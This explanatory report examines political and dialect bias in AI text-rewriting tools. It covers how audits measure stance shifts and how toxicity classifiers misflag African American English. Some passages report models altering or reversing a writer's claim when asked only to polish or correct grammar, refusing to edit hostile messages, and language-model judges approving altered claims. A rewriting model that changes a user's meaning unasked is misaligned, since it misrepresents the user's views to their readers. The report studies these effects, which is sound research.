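# Political and demographic bias when language models rewrite text

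## What automatic rewriting is and what would make it biased

In automatic rewriting, software takes a person's text and returns a changed version meant to replace it. Spelling checkers have done a little of this for decades. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, rewrite a whole message in seconds, and the writer sends the result under their own name. The practice is common. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, classified a representative sample of the chatbot's messages. According to a Harvard summary of the paper, 40% of work-related messages involve writing. About two-thirds of those concern existing text, including requests for critiques and summaries as well as edits.

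Rewriting software may alter a conservative's post and a progressive's post by different amounts or in different directions. The same may be true of a text in Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools teach, and one in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak. Finding out whether this happens requires measurement, but what to measure depends on how the software produces a rewrite and on what "biased" means.

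### From draft to rewrite

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for each token that might come next. The software picks one and adds it to the sequence, and the model computes again. The linguist Emily Bender told The Texas Tribune (2025) that such systems repeatedly answer the question "what is the likely next word". That is an accurate description of the output loop, but it doesn't tell us how good the output is.

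In a rewriting tool, the model's input begins with text from two parties. The platform or developer supplies a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text. The user supplies the draft and a request. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, used a typical request: "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, a developer's instructions generally prevail over a user's when they conflict. OpenAI acknowledges in the same document that users may not know the developer's instructions exist.

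A language model rewrites a draft by generating a new text, whereas a spelling checker corrects the existing one. The draft's words are very likely to recur in the new text, but an odd phrase tends to be replaced when a smoother one is more probable. The output also varies by chance. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) collected five versions of each post under each of three wordings of the request, so that no result would depend on a single output.

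Training determines which outputs are probable. A model first learns from a vast body of text, and then people rate or compare its candidate answers. The developer can use those ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score outputs, and then adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, describe such procedures as encouraging responses that sound reasonable and consistent. A request like "improve my post" specifies almost nothing about the result, so the rewrite will follow whatever raters tended to reward. If raters like calm, courteous, balanced prose, users will get it. If raters also lean to one side politically, rewrites may pick up some of that lean, although the outputs alone cannot show how much comes from the raters and how much from the text the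 model first learned from.

### Four kinds of rewriting

Suppose someone posts, "Ain't no way these clowns on city council need another tax hike. Every working man on this street is already broke!!" Four different requests would give four different results if a model followed each one strictly.

| Kind | Purpose | The post afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing | Fluency, clarity or professionalism, with no request to change the message | There is no way these clowns on the city council need another tax increase. Every working man on this street is already broke. |
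| Civility rewriting | Removing insults, profanity or hostility | Ain't no way city council needs another tax hike. Every working man on this street is already broke!! |
| Inclusive-language editing | Replacing words judged to exclude or demean a group | Ain't no way these clowns on city council need another tax hike. Every working person on this street is already broke!! |
| Neutral rewriting | Making a partisan text neutral | The city council is considering another tax increase. Some residents say they cannot afford one. |

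The technical literature calls civility rewriting "detoxification". Real tools don't separate the kinds of rewriting as neatly as the table does. For example, Chen and Chen's polishing request didn't ask for civility, but Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, rewrote "some drunk moron will start another one soon" as "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs".

Neutral rewriting is the least clearly defined of the four, because "neutral" can mean removing the writer's position or reporting it without endorsing it. The invented example removes it, so a reader can no longer tell that the writer opposes the tax. *Polistemics* (2026), an evaluation of language models as go-betweens in politics and elections, includes a prompt for the reporting kind. The model must restate a party's reasons in the third person, open with a bare statement of the party's stance, keep the original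 intensity and not "soften or sanitize their claims". The same prompt lets the model lengthen a short text with "rhetorical emphasis", which is hard to reconcile with keeping the original intensity.

### Where people meet these tools

For more than two years, LinkedIn ran one of the most prominent polishers, a button that rewrote a member's post before publication. The company replaced the tool with a proofreader at the end of July 2026, according to *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool* adds that the withdrawal covers private messages too, and quotes the chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, as saying that the replacement "proofreads your words, but does not change your voice". LinkedIn's stated concern was the flood of machine-written posts, not politics. Ryan Roslansky, as chief executive,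 had also told Bloomberg that the tool was less popular than he expected because members feared a backlash for sounding artificial, according to Entrepreneur.

Other products still use this design. Apple's *Use Writing Tools to write, improve and summarise content on Mac* describes a rewriter that works in most places a person can type, including third-party apps. WhatsApp's *Get the Tone of Your Message Right with Private Writing Help* describes a feature that offers "professional, funny, or supportive" versions of a message before the user sends it. Nextdoor (2023), the neighbourhood network, announced tests of a feature that suggests kinder wording when a comment triggers its "Kindness Reminder". Google Docs has offered suggestions for more inclusive wording. X's "Explain this post" is similar but adds context to a post without rewriting it.

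Writers can decline the suggestions in all of these cases, but faculty at Texas State University were under more pressure to revise. In October 2025, according to The Texas Tribune, administrators flagged 280 courses and told faculty to remove wording that the university did not consider neutral. They supplied a prompt to paste into an AI assistant, instructing it to find language that "signals advocacy, prescriptive conclusions, affective outcomes or ideological commitments" and offer three versions without it. Faculty had until December 10, and courses that missed the deadline risked being dropped from the spring schedule. Aimee Villarreal, head of the campus chapter of the American Association of University Professors, said this may have pushed some colleagues to use the AI tool.

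### What an edit can change

An edit can change a text's claim, the strength of that claim, the tone, and the signs of who wrote it. In the invented post, the claim is that the council should not raise taxes because residents cannot pay. "No way" and "every" make the claim strong, while "clowns" and the exclamation marks set the tone. "Ain't no way", which is common in AAE and in white Southern speech, is a clue to who wrote the post. Strictly speaking, polishing should leave the claim and its strength unchanged, yet the request to polish is the one that eliminated "ain't".

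Even when asked only to fix grammar, a language model can change a text's claim. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave three commercial models essays on self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021. One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, returned "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped the hedge "perhaps". This reversed the student's premise, so the conclusion no longer followed. The model had also been given an expert's feedback on the essay, which may explain some of the changes but not the reversed comparison.

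A rewrite can change how strongly a claim is made without changing the claim itself. Tsirtsis and colleagues imagine a user who writes that AI "might be a useful tool" in education and gets back "Let's embrace the potential of AI", which keeps the user's position but loses the caution. A rewrite can also remove a message's tone while keeping its subject matter. Chen and Chen trained a classifier to rank human messages by toxicity, meaning how hostile or rude they are, and then tested it on versions that Llama had polished. The classifier kept 42% of its ability to rank by toxicity, compared with 67% for politeness and 98% for identifying the topic. The sender may want this change in tone, but it also means that a person with good reason to be angry no longer sounds angry.

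The model may also refuse to edit the text. Llama refused 7.5% of the messages in Chen and Chen's toxicity set, nearly all of them at the hostile end. An early version of Apple's writing tools showed a warning for text with swearing, drugs or violence but still made suggestions, according to Digital Watch's *AI writing tools in Apple’s iOS 18.1 come with content restrictions*. OpenAI instructs its models to correct the grammar of text a user supplies even when they would refuse to write such text themselves. Refusals need to be counted separately because researchers usually drop them before computing averages, as Chen and Chen did and as Tsirtsis and colleagues did. If one group's posts were refused more often than another's, the averages would not show it.

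### Three senses of bias

In the simplest sense, a rewriting tool is biased if it treats similar texts differently. Suppose two posts match in length, grammar and intensity of tone, but one opposes a tax rise and the other supports it. If the tool softens the first and leaves the second unchanged, the difference in treatment comes from the position each post takes. Researchers call two such texts a matched pair.

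A tool can pass that test and still affect one group more than another, because groups can differ in how often their texts contain what the tool is asked to remove. These frequencies are called base rates. Llama, for example, removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it. If, hypothetically, 10% of one group's posts and 30% of another's contained profanity, a tool that removed it at that rate would alter about 8 in 100 posts from the first group and 25 in 100 from the second. Chen and Chen did not compare political or racial groups, so their figures illustrate how a gap can arise but not which groups it affects. Whether such a gap is unfair depends on whether the rule has a good purpose and removes only what it is meant to remove. Few people object when a tool alters more posts from a group that makes more threats, but it is harder to defend removing a dialect word because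 a classifier mistakes it for an insult.

A rule can also favour one side even when it is applied evenly. Texas State's guidance discouraged the words "dismantling" and "decolonizing" and suggested changing "Combating Racism in Healthcare" to "Race and Public Health in America". Those words are used mostly by the academic left, and to a scholar who thinks racism in healthcare is an established fact, the new title deletes a finding. Texas officials say such reviews serve transparency and accountability, and there is a case that a catalogue should name a subject and leave the conclusion to the class. Civility rules can also change which side they favour. Open Terms Archive's *LinkedIn removes hate speech protections for transgender individuals* records that LinkedIn's harassment policy, which covers disparaging remarks about a person's inherent traits, no longer gives race or gender identity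 as examples of such traits. That policy governed moderation, not the post improver, but civility rewriters built on the old and new wordings could treat the same post about a transgender colleague differently, even if each applied its rule consistently.

### The dispute over a neutral baseline

Aldahoul and colleagues object to the term "political bias". Bias in statistics is the distance between an estimate and the truth, so they argue that political bias must mean distance from political neutrality, which nobody has defined. They prefer to measure ideology, a pattern of positions that can be compared with those of voters, judges or legislators. Their objection is a good one for chatbots that answer questions about abortion or taxes, since there is no agreed midpoint to measure the answers against.

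A rewrite, unlike an answer, can be compared with the writer's own text. Tsirtsis and colleagues score the stance of each original, *x*, and of its rewrite, *y*, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and take the difference, *y* − *x*. If a supporter's post goes from 0.7 to 0.8 and an opponent's from 0.2 to 0.3, the tool has pushed both towards "in favour", and we can tell this without knowing which score is neutral. Developers also treat the original as the standard. OpenAI tells its models to make only the changes the user asked for when transforming a text. Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), says that someone who wants better flow in an essay probably does not want substantive edits to its content.

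The reply works best for polishing. In civility or neutral rewriting, the user or the platform has requested a change, so the rewrite is partly meant to differ from the original. The useful comparison is whether one group's texts were changed more than the other's for the same offence. The reply does not answer Aldahoul and colleagues' objection for the third sense of bias, because comparing a rewrite with the original can show how much a rule removed, but not whether the rule was right.

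Another problem with judging rewrites strictly against the writer's text is that a model can score perfectly by changing nothing. Abdulhai and colleagues partly address this by comparing the models' edits with the students' own revisions after the same feedback. The students' changes were smaller and went in various directions, while the models' changes were large and mostly went in one direction. A hired copyeditor might have been a fairer comparison, though, because the students were revising their own work.

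### Two worries

One worry is that civility and fairness rules silence conservatives. On this view, software that follows a list of exclusionary words favours one camp's vocabulary, because it replaces "mankind" or "illegal alien" but leaves the other camp's loaded terms unchanged. The models' own leanings would add to the problem. Aldahoul and colleagues cite audits that frequently find liberal-leaning answers to political questionnaires, though their own comparison of 43 models found the same model to the left of strong Democrats on one issue and to the right of strong Republicans on another. OpenAI treats preachiness as a failing, and one of its examples of bad behaviour is a model that recommends "a critical, inclusive mindset" to someone who asks whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day. An editing tool with the same habit would add opinions to a person's post that the person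 never held.

The other worry is that such rules silence minorities. Software that has learned what is professional or polite from mostly standard prose may classify AAE as incorrect and anger about racism as abusive. Aldahoul and colleagues cite an audit that found covert racism in language models, which associated negative attributes with speakers of AAE. Human enforcement has had similar problems. Morris (2020) reported in *Nextdoor’s CEO wants to do for community what Jane Fonda did* that some of Nextdoor's volunteer moderators deleted Black Lives Matter content in the summer of 2020.

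The worries about conservatives and about dialect can both be true, though people tend to argue as if one rules out the other. A tool could replace "mankind" in one post and "ain't" in the next, and a Black conservative might lose both from the same paragraph. The complaints also use different senses of bias. Conservatives mostly object to the rule itself or to unequal treatment of similar texts, whereas the concern about dialect is more often that one rule affects some speakers more than others. Testing a tool on a matched pair of partisan posts, however well made, will not show how it treats African American English (AAE).

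## How unequal editing is measured

An auditor can test whether a rewriting tool treats two groups differently by running texts from both groups through it and comparing the changes. The comparison is the harder step because the two groups' texts usually differ in more than one way, the tool rewrites the same text differently each time, and the software that scores the rewrites makes errors.

### Choosing and matching the texts

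An auditor has to know which side each text takes before scoring begins. Tsirtsis and colleagues used two collections that came with stance labels. One holds tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The other holds single sentences from the web on eight topics, including gun control and the minimum wage. For each topic they drew equal numbers of texts from both sides, up to 200 each. This balance keeps the average change from mostly reflecting whichever side has more texts in the collection.

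Even when a sample has equal numbers of posts from each side, the posts may differ in other ways. Opponents of gun control may write shorter posts than supporters, or swear or joke more, and a tool could react to any of these differences. Auditors can avoid this problem by using matched pairs, which are posts that differ only in the side they take. One pair might be "Raising the minimum wage will wreck towns like mine" and "Freezing the minimum wage will wreck towns like mine", which have the same length, tone and grammar. If the tool consistently treats the two sides differently across many such pairs, the side taken is the only good explanation. Audits of dialect use the same design, with each message written in both AAE and SAE.

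Mirrored sentences can sound unlike anything a real person would write. Each side of a dispute has its own arguments, and swapping a word in a conservative's complaint rarely produces the complaint a progressive would have made. An auditor can instead pair real posts from each side by length, topic and rudeness. These posts sound natural, but the pairs never match exactly, and if a classifier judged the rudeness, its errors carry over into the matching.

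Another option is to compare each person's writing with and without AI help. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political propositions and then edit an AI-generated version of each until it reflected their opinion. The writer's education, views and skill are the same in both versions, so they cannot explain a difference between them. This works well for measuring the effect of AI help on writers in general. But to test whether the effect is larger for Conservative voters than for Labour voters, researchers must again compare different people, which brings back the problem of matching them.

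### Rewriting each text several times

Outputs vary with chance and with the wording of the request, so Tsirtsis and colleagues collected 15 rewrites of each post, five for each of three requests: "Improve the following post", "Make the following post more engaging" and "Write a more polished version of the following post". A shift that appeared only under the "engaging" request would be weak evidence about polishing, because the two requests have different goals.

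Abdulhai and colleagues varied the instruction, using five that ranged from correcting grammar to expanding the essay. They based these on what participants in a separate experiment had asked a chatbot to do. Röttger and colleagues varied the input, giving the model a numerical rating of the writer's opinion, a list of bullet points or a full paragraph. Only the full paragraph is a text to rewrite, so an average over all three inputs mixes editing with ghostwriting.

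Some outputs never reach the analysis. When Tsirtsis and colleagues had nine models rewrite tweets, between 0.3% and 8.9% of outputs were refusals, depending on the model. They also excluded any rewrite that took the opposite side from the original, reasoning that few users would publish a post that contradicted them. That is sensible, but for Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, the rule excluded 61% of rewrites of anti-feminist tweets and 0.4% of rewrites of feminist ones. An exclusion like this discards the largest changes, nearly all of them from one side. Any audit with such a filter needs to repeat its analysis with the excluded rewrites included, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did, reaching the same conclusions.

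### Splitting the change in stance

The stance change, *y* − *x* (the rewrite's score minus the original's), can combine two effects. In an invented example, posts against a policy move from 0.20 to 0.28 on average, a change of +0.08, and posts in favour move from 0.80 to 0.82, a change of +0.02.

The directional shift is the average of the two changes, (0.08 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.05. The pull to the centre is half the difference between them, (0.08 − 0.02) / 2 = 0.03. Opponents' posts rise by the sum of the shift and the pull, 0.08, because both move them in the same direction. The pull partly offsets the shift for supporters' posts, so they rise by only 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02.

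Either effect can occur alone. A tool that moved opponents from 0.20 to 0.25 and supporters from 0.80 to 0.75 would have a pull to the centre of 0.05 and no directional shift, so it would weaken everyone's opinion without helping either side. An auditor who ignored the signs and averaged the size of the changes would get 0.05 for both this tool and the one in the invented example, and would miss that only the second favours the policy. A negative pull means the rewrites are more extreme than the originals.

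Scores cannot exceed 1, so a post at 0.80 has little room to rise, and its small change may partly reflect that limit. Statisticians often convert such scores to log-odds, the logarithm of *x* / (1 − *x*), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. On that scale, opponents' posts move by 0.44 and supporters' by 0.13, so the imbalance remains, though a smaller one might disappear.

The auditor then has to allow for repeated measurements. Fifteen rewrites of one tweet are not 15 independent pieces of evidence, because a joke that the model takes literally may distort all 15. At 400 tweets per topic there are 6,000 rewrites, and a calculation that treated them as 6,000 separate tweets would report far too much certainty. Tsirtsis and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model, which breaks each change into parts:

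*y* − *x* = average change + effect of the original's side + offset for this post + offset for this request + remaining noise

The offsets account for anything peculiar to one post or one wording. If the analyst codes opposing posts as −½ and supporting posts as +½, the average change in the invented example is the directional shift, 0.05, and the effect of side is −0.06, which is twice the pull to the centre with its sign reversed. If the codes were 0 and 1, the term that gave the average change would instead be 0.08, the change for opponents alone. Readers therefore need to know the coding to compare published figures.

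To compare groups of people, the analyst adds a term for the group. Tsirtsis and colleagues had no such term because their labels record a post's side on an issue rather than its writer's party. A shift towards gun control goes against what most American conservatives want, but it is a finding about posts on gun control, not about conservative writers.

### Base rates

Measuring bias in civility rewriting requires a further step, counting the posts that contain insults in each group, because groups' base rates may differ. If an editor changes 30 of 100 posts from group A and 15 of 100 from group B, it has changed group A's posts twice as often. That gap could reflect bias, or it could arise because more of group A's posts contained insults.

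| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 100 | 100 |
| Posts the editor changed | 30 | 15 |
| Posts with insults (the editor changed all of them) | 24 | 12 |
| Posts without insults | 76 | 88 |
| Insult-free posts the editor changed | 6 (7.9%) | 3 (3.4%) |

The editor changed every insulting post from both groups. Group A wrote 12 more of these than group B, which accounts for 12 of its 15 extra changes. The gap between the overall rates of 30% and 15% is therefore a poor measure of unequal treatment, although it does show which group the rule affects more. The gap between 7.9% and 3.4% among posts without insults does suggest unequal treatment, but six changed posts against three could easily be luck. The same percentages in 1,000 posts per group would be hard to attribute to chance.

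These figures depend on who decides what counts as an insult. Suppose a second labeller decides that four of the six insult-free posts the editor changed in group A were insulting after all. Group A now has 28 insulting posts and 72 insult-free ones, and the editor changed two of those 72, or 2.8%. Group B's figure is still 3.4%, so the evidence of unequal treatment has disappeared.

The second labeller might be right, but a labeller who mistakes a group's ordinary speech for abuse would produce the same table and make an unfair editor look fair. The worst case is an audit that takes its labels from the same classifier the editor uses to find insults, because every mistaken edit then counts as correct and the editor can't fail.

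Labellers disagree in ways that correlate with politics. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares student ratings of transcripts from three US programmes in February 2019 with scores from Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. The students rated *Hannity* on Fox News the most uncivil, followed by *The Rachel Maddow Show* on MSNBC and then *PBS NewsHour*. Perspective also rated Fox the most uncivil, but it rated PBS as more uncivil than MSNBC. It largely missed sarcasm. The students gave one MSNBC passage mocking the White House 7.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most uncivil, while Perspective gave it 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

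If an editor softens a sarcastic post from the left, an audit with Perspective's labels would probably count the post as insult-free and the edit as a sign of bias against the left. With the students' labels, the post would count as insulting and the edit as appropriate. The students were all undergraduates at one university, so their labels are not neutral either.

### Whether incivility differs by party

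Which political side is less civil varies by setting. *F*** You Biden* (2026) found that Republican posts on X were more toxic during the 2024 US presidential campaign, but that Democratic posts attracted more toxic replies, a difference driven by hostility from the other party. The base rates of toxicity would therefore differ between a tool that edits posts and one that edits replies on the same platform.

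Among ordinary users, the gap in toxicity between left and right is often small. *Mapping Election Toxicity on Social Media across Issue, Ideology, and Psychosocial Dimensions* (2026) classed 21.4% of right-leaning election posts as toxic, 18.9% of left-leaning posts and 4.0% of neutral ones. An editor that changed every toxic post and nothing else would alter about 21 in 100 posts from the right and 19 in 100 from the left. If an audit found that an editor changed 40 and 20 instead, a gap in toxicity this small could not explain the difference. In the paper's data, the average intensity of toxicity was higher on the right overall, but higher on the left for posts about the economy, healthcare and welfare, and guns.

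On YouTube, by contrast, people who commented only on liberal channels had a higher mean toxicity score (0.252) than those who commented only on conservative channels (0.215), according to *Asymmetric Dynamics of Partisan Warriors in YouTube Comments* (2026). This difference was much smaller than the variation within each group. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026) compared conservative discussion on two platforms and found slightly higher average toxicity on Reddit than on Truth Social, though arguments about party conflict were harsher on Truth Social.

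Törnberg and Chueri (2025), in *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies*, used a language model, checked against human coders, to label incivility in 13.8 million tweets by members of parliament in 26 countries. Severe incivility was most common among nationalist and radical-right parties, at about 10% of tweets in 2017 and 13% in 2021–2022. Mainstream conservatives had lower rates than social democrats in both periods (0.9% against 2.6%, then 4.4% against 5.6%). Grouping all right-wing parties together would hide this difference. Incivility was well above average in tweets about migration or law and order and well below average in tweets about the economy.

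An auditor can't take a base rate from any of these and has to count the offences in the posts being tested. Most of the figures are also toxicity scores, so they have the same labelling problem.

### Similarity scores

Embedding similarity is a quick way to check whether a rewrite has kept its meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with a score of 1 for the same direction. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, had three language models polish stories, abstracts, speeches and other texts. They found that 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95 and concluded that the core content had survived. But in the same study, rewriting congressional speeches made a classifier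 more likely to label the speaker a Democrat.

A rewrite can reverse a text's stance and still have a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original. In a simplified embedding with only two numbers, one for topic and one for stance, a post in favour of a policy might be (1, 0.15) and a post against it (1, −0.15). Their cosine similarity is (1 − 0.0225) / (1 + 0.0225), or about 0.956. Real embeddings do not store stance in a single number, but topic tends to dominate them in much the same way.

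In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with a negated version that Cao wrote. Eight of nine embedding models scored the original as closer to the negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. In a larger set, the negation scored closer in roughly a quarter of cases, even when people had rated the paraphrase as nearly equivalent in meaning. Cao also found that some models give scores of 0.6 or more to sentences on different subjects, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean the same thing for every model.

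Sourati and colleagues checked some rewrites by hand. Four of the authors rated 20 pairs for similarity, with an average score of 2.97 out of 3. All 20 came from a Reddit forum for short fiction, where posts usually have no political stance that a rewrite could remove.

Telling the embedding model to attend to stance is not enough to fix this. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, asked models to find arguments that supported or attacked a given claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best of the three models, 39.7% of the arguments retrieved were on the right topic but the wrong side. Extra training cut that to 2%, but on another test set the retrained model returned more arguments that took the requested side on the wrong topic.

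Similarity scores are still useful for catching gross failures, such as a rewrite about a different subject. They can also show the direction of a change if there is a baseline for comparison, such as the students' own revisions in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues. But edits that shift texts in the same direction in an embedding space don't necessarily shift them towards a political side.

### Classifiers for stance and authorship

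Embeddings do contain information about stance that a classifier can extract. For each topic, Tsirtsis and colleagues separately averaged the embeddings of posts labelled "in favour" and those labelled "against", then scored new texts by which average they were closer to. With this method, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which often retrieved the wrong side for Sparacino and colleagues, classified 85% of the tweets correctly. Combining five such classifiers raised accuracy to about 87%, ranging from 82% on feminism to 92% on climate change.

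Even the combined classifier gets roughly one tweet in seven wrong, though some of its errors don't affect the measurement. If it scores every post on a topic 0.05 too high, for example, subtracting *x* from *y* removes the error. Errors that depend on style are more worrying because polishing changes style. The score measures the classifier's confidence that a text is in favour, not how strongly the writer feels. Clear prose may be easier to classify than a garbled tweet, so polishing may move a tweet's score away from 0.5 and make it look more extreme even when the opinion is unchanged. This would create a directional shift only if it affected one side more than the other, which is a good reason to trust the directional figure more.

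One of their examples shows that a single score can be hard to interpret. A tweet in the atheism set reads, in part, "People keep asking if I'm going to be a vicar". Gemma 3 27B's rewrite added a request for prayers, and the score fell from 0.231 to 0.061, much further "against" atheism. The rewrite certainly sounds more devout, but it is debatable whether the writer's view of atheism changed at all.

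Tone can also cause errors. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, point out that people can express the same stance in positive or negative language. "I love that this bill is dead" and "I hate this bill" are both against the bill. A classifier that has partly learned to detect negative wording will record a change of stance when a tool has only made an angry post calmer. This error would be most misleading in tests of civility rewriting. Tsirtsis and colleagues checked their scores by adding political viewpoints to the system prompt. As the viewpoint became more conservative, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed, so their scores do respond to politics.

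Classifiers that predict an author's traits measure whether a rewritten text still sounds like the person who wrote it. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers on original texts and then applied them to the rewrites. To study party affiliation, they used speeches by 710 members of Congress. The classifiers' F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.664 on the originals to 0.591 on the rewrites, compared with 0.490 for random guessing. Classifiers this close to random guessing can detect an average tendency across hundreds of speeches, but a changed prediction for one speech is very weak evidence that rewriting obscured the speaker's party.

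Another problem is that the classifiers were trained on a record that runs from the 1870s to the 2010s. Both parties changed their vocabulary and many of their positions over that time, so the classifiers may have learned some features of the period along with those of the party. The training material also contained no polished text. A guess of "Democrat" could mean that the rewrite resembles Democratic speech, or only that the classifier tends to label unfamiliar text "Democrat".

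### Language models and people as judges

Asking a language model whether a rewrite has kept its meaning avoids some of these problems, since the model can compare the two texts claim by claim, though it may not do so. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change, such as "often" to "always", in each of 80 passages. Four models judged two versions of each passage. The first had only the planted change. In the second, the changed sentence stayed word for word, but Gemma 4 31B, one of the four judges, had rewritten everything around it. A careful judge should reject both versions, since both contain the planted change.

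All four models approved the altered claim more often when the surrounding prose had also been rewritten, by between 23 and 60 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Flash approved 12 of 73 edits that changed only the claim and 60 of 77 full rewrites. In one case it described the change as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" but still approved the rewrite. This is a problem for audits of polishing, where a small change to a claim nearly always comes with changes to the surrounding prose.

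A short checklist helped a great deal. When Kaliutau told the judges to check each claim for certainty, frequency, scope and so on, three of them approved at most one altered passage each, though Gemma 4 31B still approved 19 of 80. The experiment included no honest full paraphrases, so it can't show how many good rewrites the checklist would reject. Most of the rewrites that Kaliutau inspected also seemed to contain other shifts in meaning, which makes the judges' leniency look worse. The experiment didn't test the judges for political bias. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) found that language models assign more negative sentiment to right-wing politicians than to left-wing and centrist ones, and that the effect is stronger in larger models. A constant penalty would cancel out when the auditor subtracts one score from another, but not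 if the judge gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether each post was hostile.

Asking readers is the most direct way to measure how a writer comes across. In their main study, Röttger and colleagues recruited 10,017 readers, who rated paragraphs on 29 qualities, from the writer's apparent politics to their likely income. About ten people rated each paragraph, without knowing who had written it or that AI might be involved. Some readers see more anger in every writer than other readers do, so the analysis included an offset for each reader. For most scales, it also included one for each writer and each proposition.

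Collecting human ratings is expensive. One study used 2.9 million, and few audits will repeat this for every new model. Readers also bring their own assumptions about what a conservative or an educated person sounds like, so a change in their ratings is good evidence that a writer comes across differently but weaker evidence that the text makes a different claim. The study's main political measure was how extreme a writer seemed. AI-assisted writers did seem more extreme, but this measure cannot show whether they shifted to the left or to the right.

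## How toxicity scores treat different groups' speech

Many civility rewriters rely on a classifier's toxicity score. The developer may train the rewriting model to produce low-scoring text. A platform may offer a rewrite only when a draft scores above a threshold, and the software may generate several rewrites and keep the lowest-scoring one. If the classifier scores one group's ordinary speech too high, that error can affect all of these steps.

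*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although speakers of African American English understand the second sentence as harmless. With any threshold between those scores, a rewriting tool would offer to change only the second sentence.

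### From labels to a rewriter's target

A toxicity classifier starts with people. Developers pay crowd workers to read comments, usually without any information about who wrote them, and to mark the toxic ones. The classifier then learns to predict those marks. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained one on the share of raters who called each comment toxic. If that share is *q* and the classifier's score is *p*, training reduces

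−[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)]

which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. When three of four raters call a comment toxic, training therefore moves its score towards 0.75. Nothing in the formula separates a hostile comment from one that three raters misread.

The classifier can then steer a language model. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) compares four ways to make a model's output less toxic. The simplest generates ten outputs and returns the one with the lowest toxicity score. Another, called PPLM, adjusts the model's internal state as it writes to lower the classifier's score. A third, GeDi, combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text. The fourth uses no classifier and instead trains the model further on comments that raters marked non-toxic. All four methods depend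 on the raters' labels, so they can reproduce the raters' mistakes.

### Dialect in the labels

Sap and colleagues looked for such mistakes in two collections of tweets that researchers often used to train detectors, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words, using a model built from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data. The estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the larger one.

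These correlations alone don't prove that the labels were wrong. The smaller collection began with a search for terms from a hate speech database, which may have picked up an unusual sample of AAE tweets. The classifiers that Sap and colleagues trained on the labels are stronger evidence because, even judged against those labels, they wrongly flagged AAE much more often than White-aligned English, the researchers' term for the variety typical of white users. Among tweets that annotators had not called offensive, the first classifier marked 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive and 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. The second wrongly marked 26.0% of AAE tweets and 4.5% of White-aligned tweets as abusive.

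The researchers also ran the classifiers on tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey. The first classifier gave tweets by Black authors an average 20.0% probability of being offensive, compared with 13.5% for tweets by white authors. This gap is smaller than the one for dialect, as one would expect, since many Black Americans don't use AAE in every setting. Reading the gap as bias assumes that both groups post offensive tweets at the same rate, an assumption Sap and colleagues state but could not test.

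Their last experiment varied the information given to annotators, who rated 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each condition. Without extra information, annotators judged that AAE tweets could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked annotators to consider the author's likely race. Some annotators may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that labels depend on context, but not which labels are correct.

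*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same racial pattern in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. It also cites a 2022 finding that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Factors other than dialect can also raise toxicity scores. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes found that a toxicity-scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

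### What detoxified models lost

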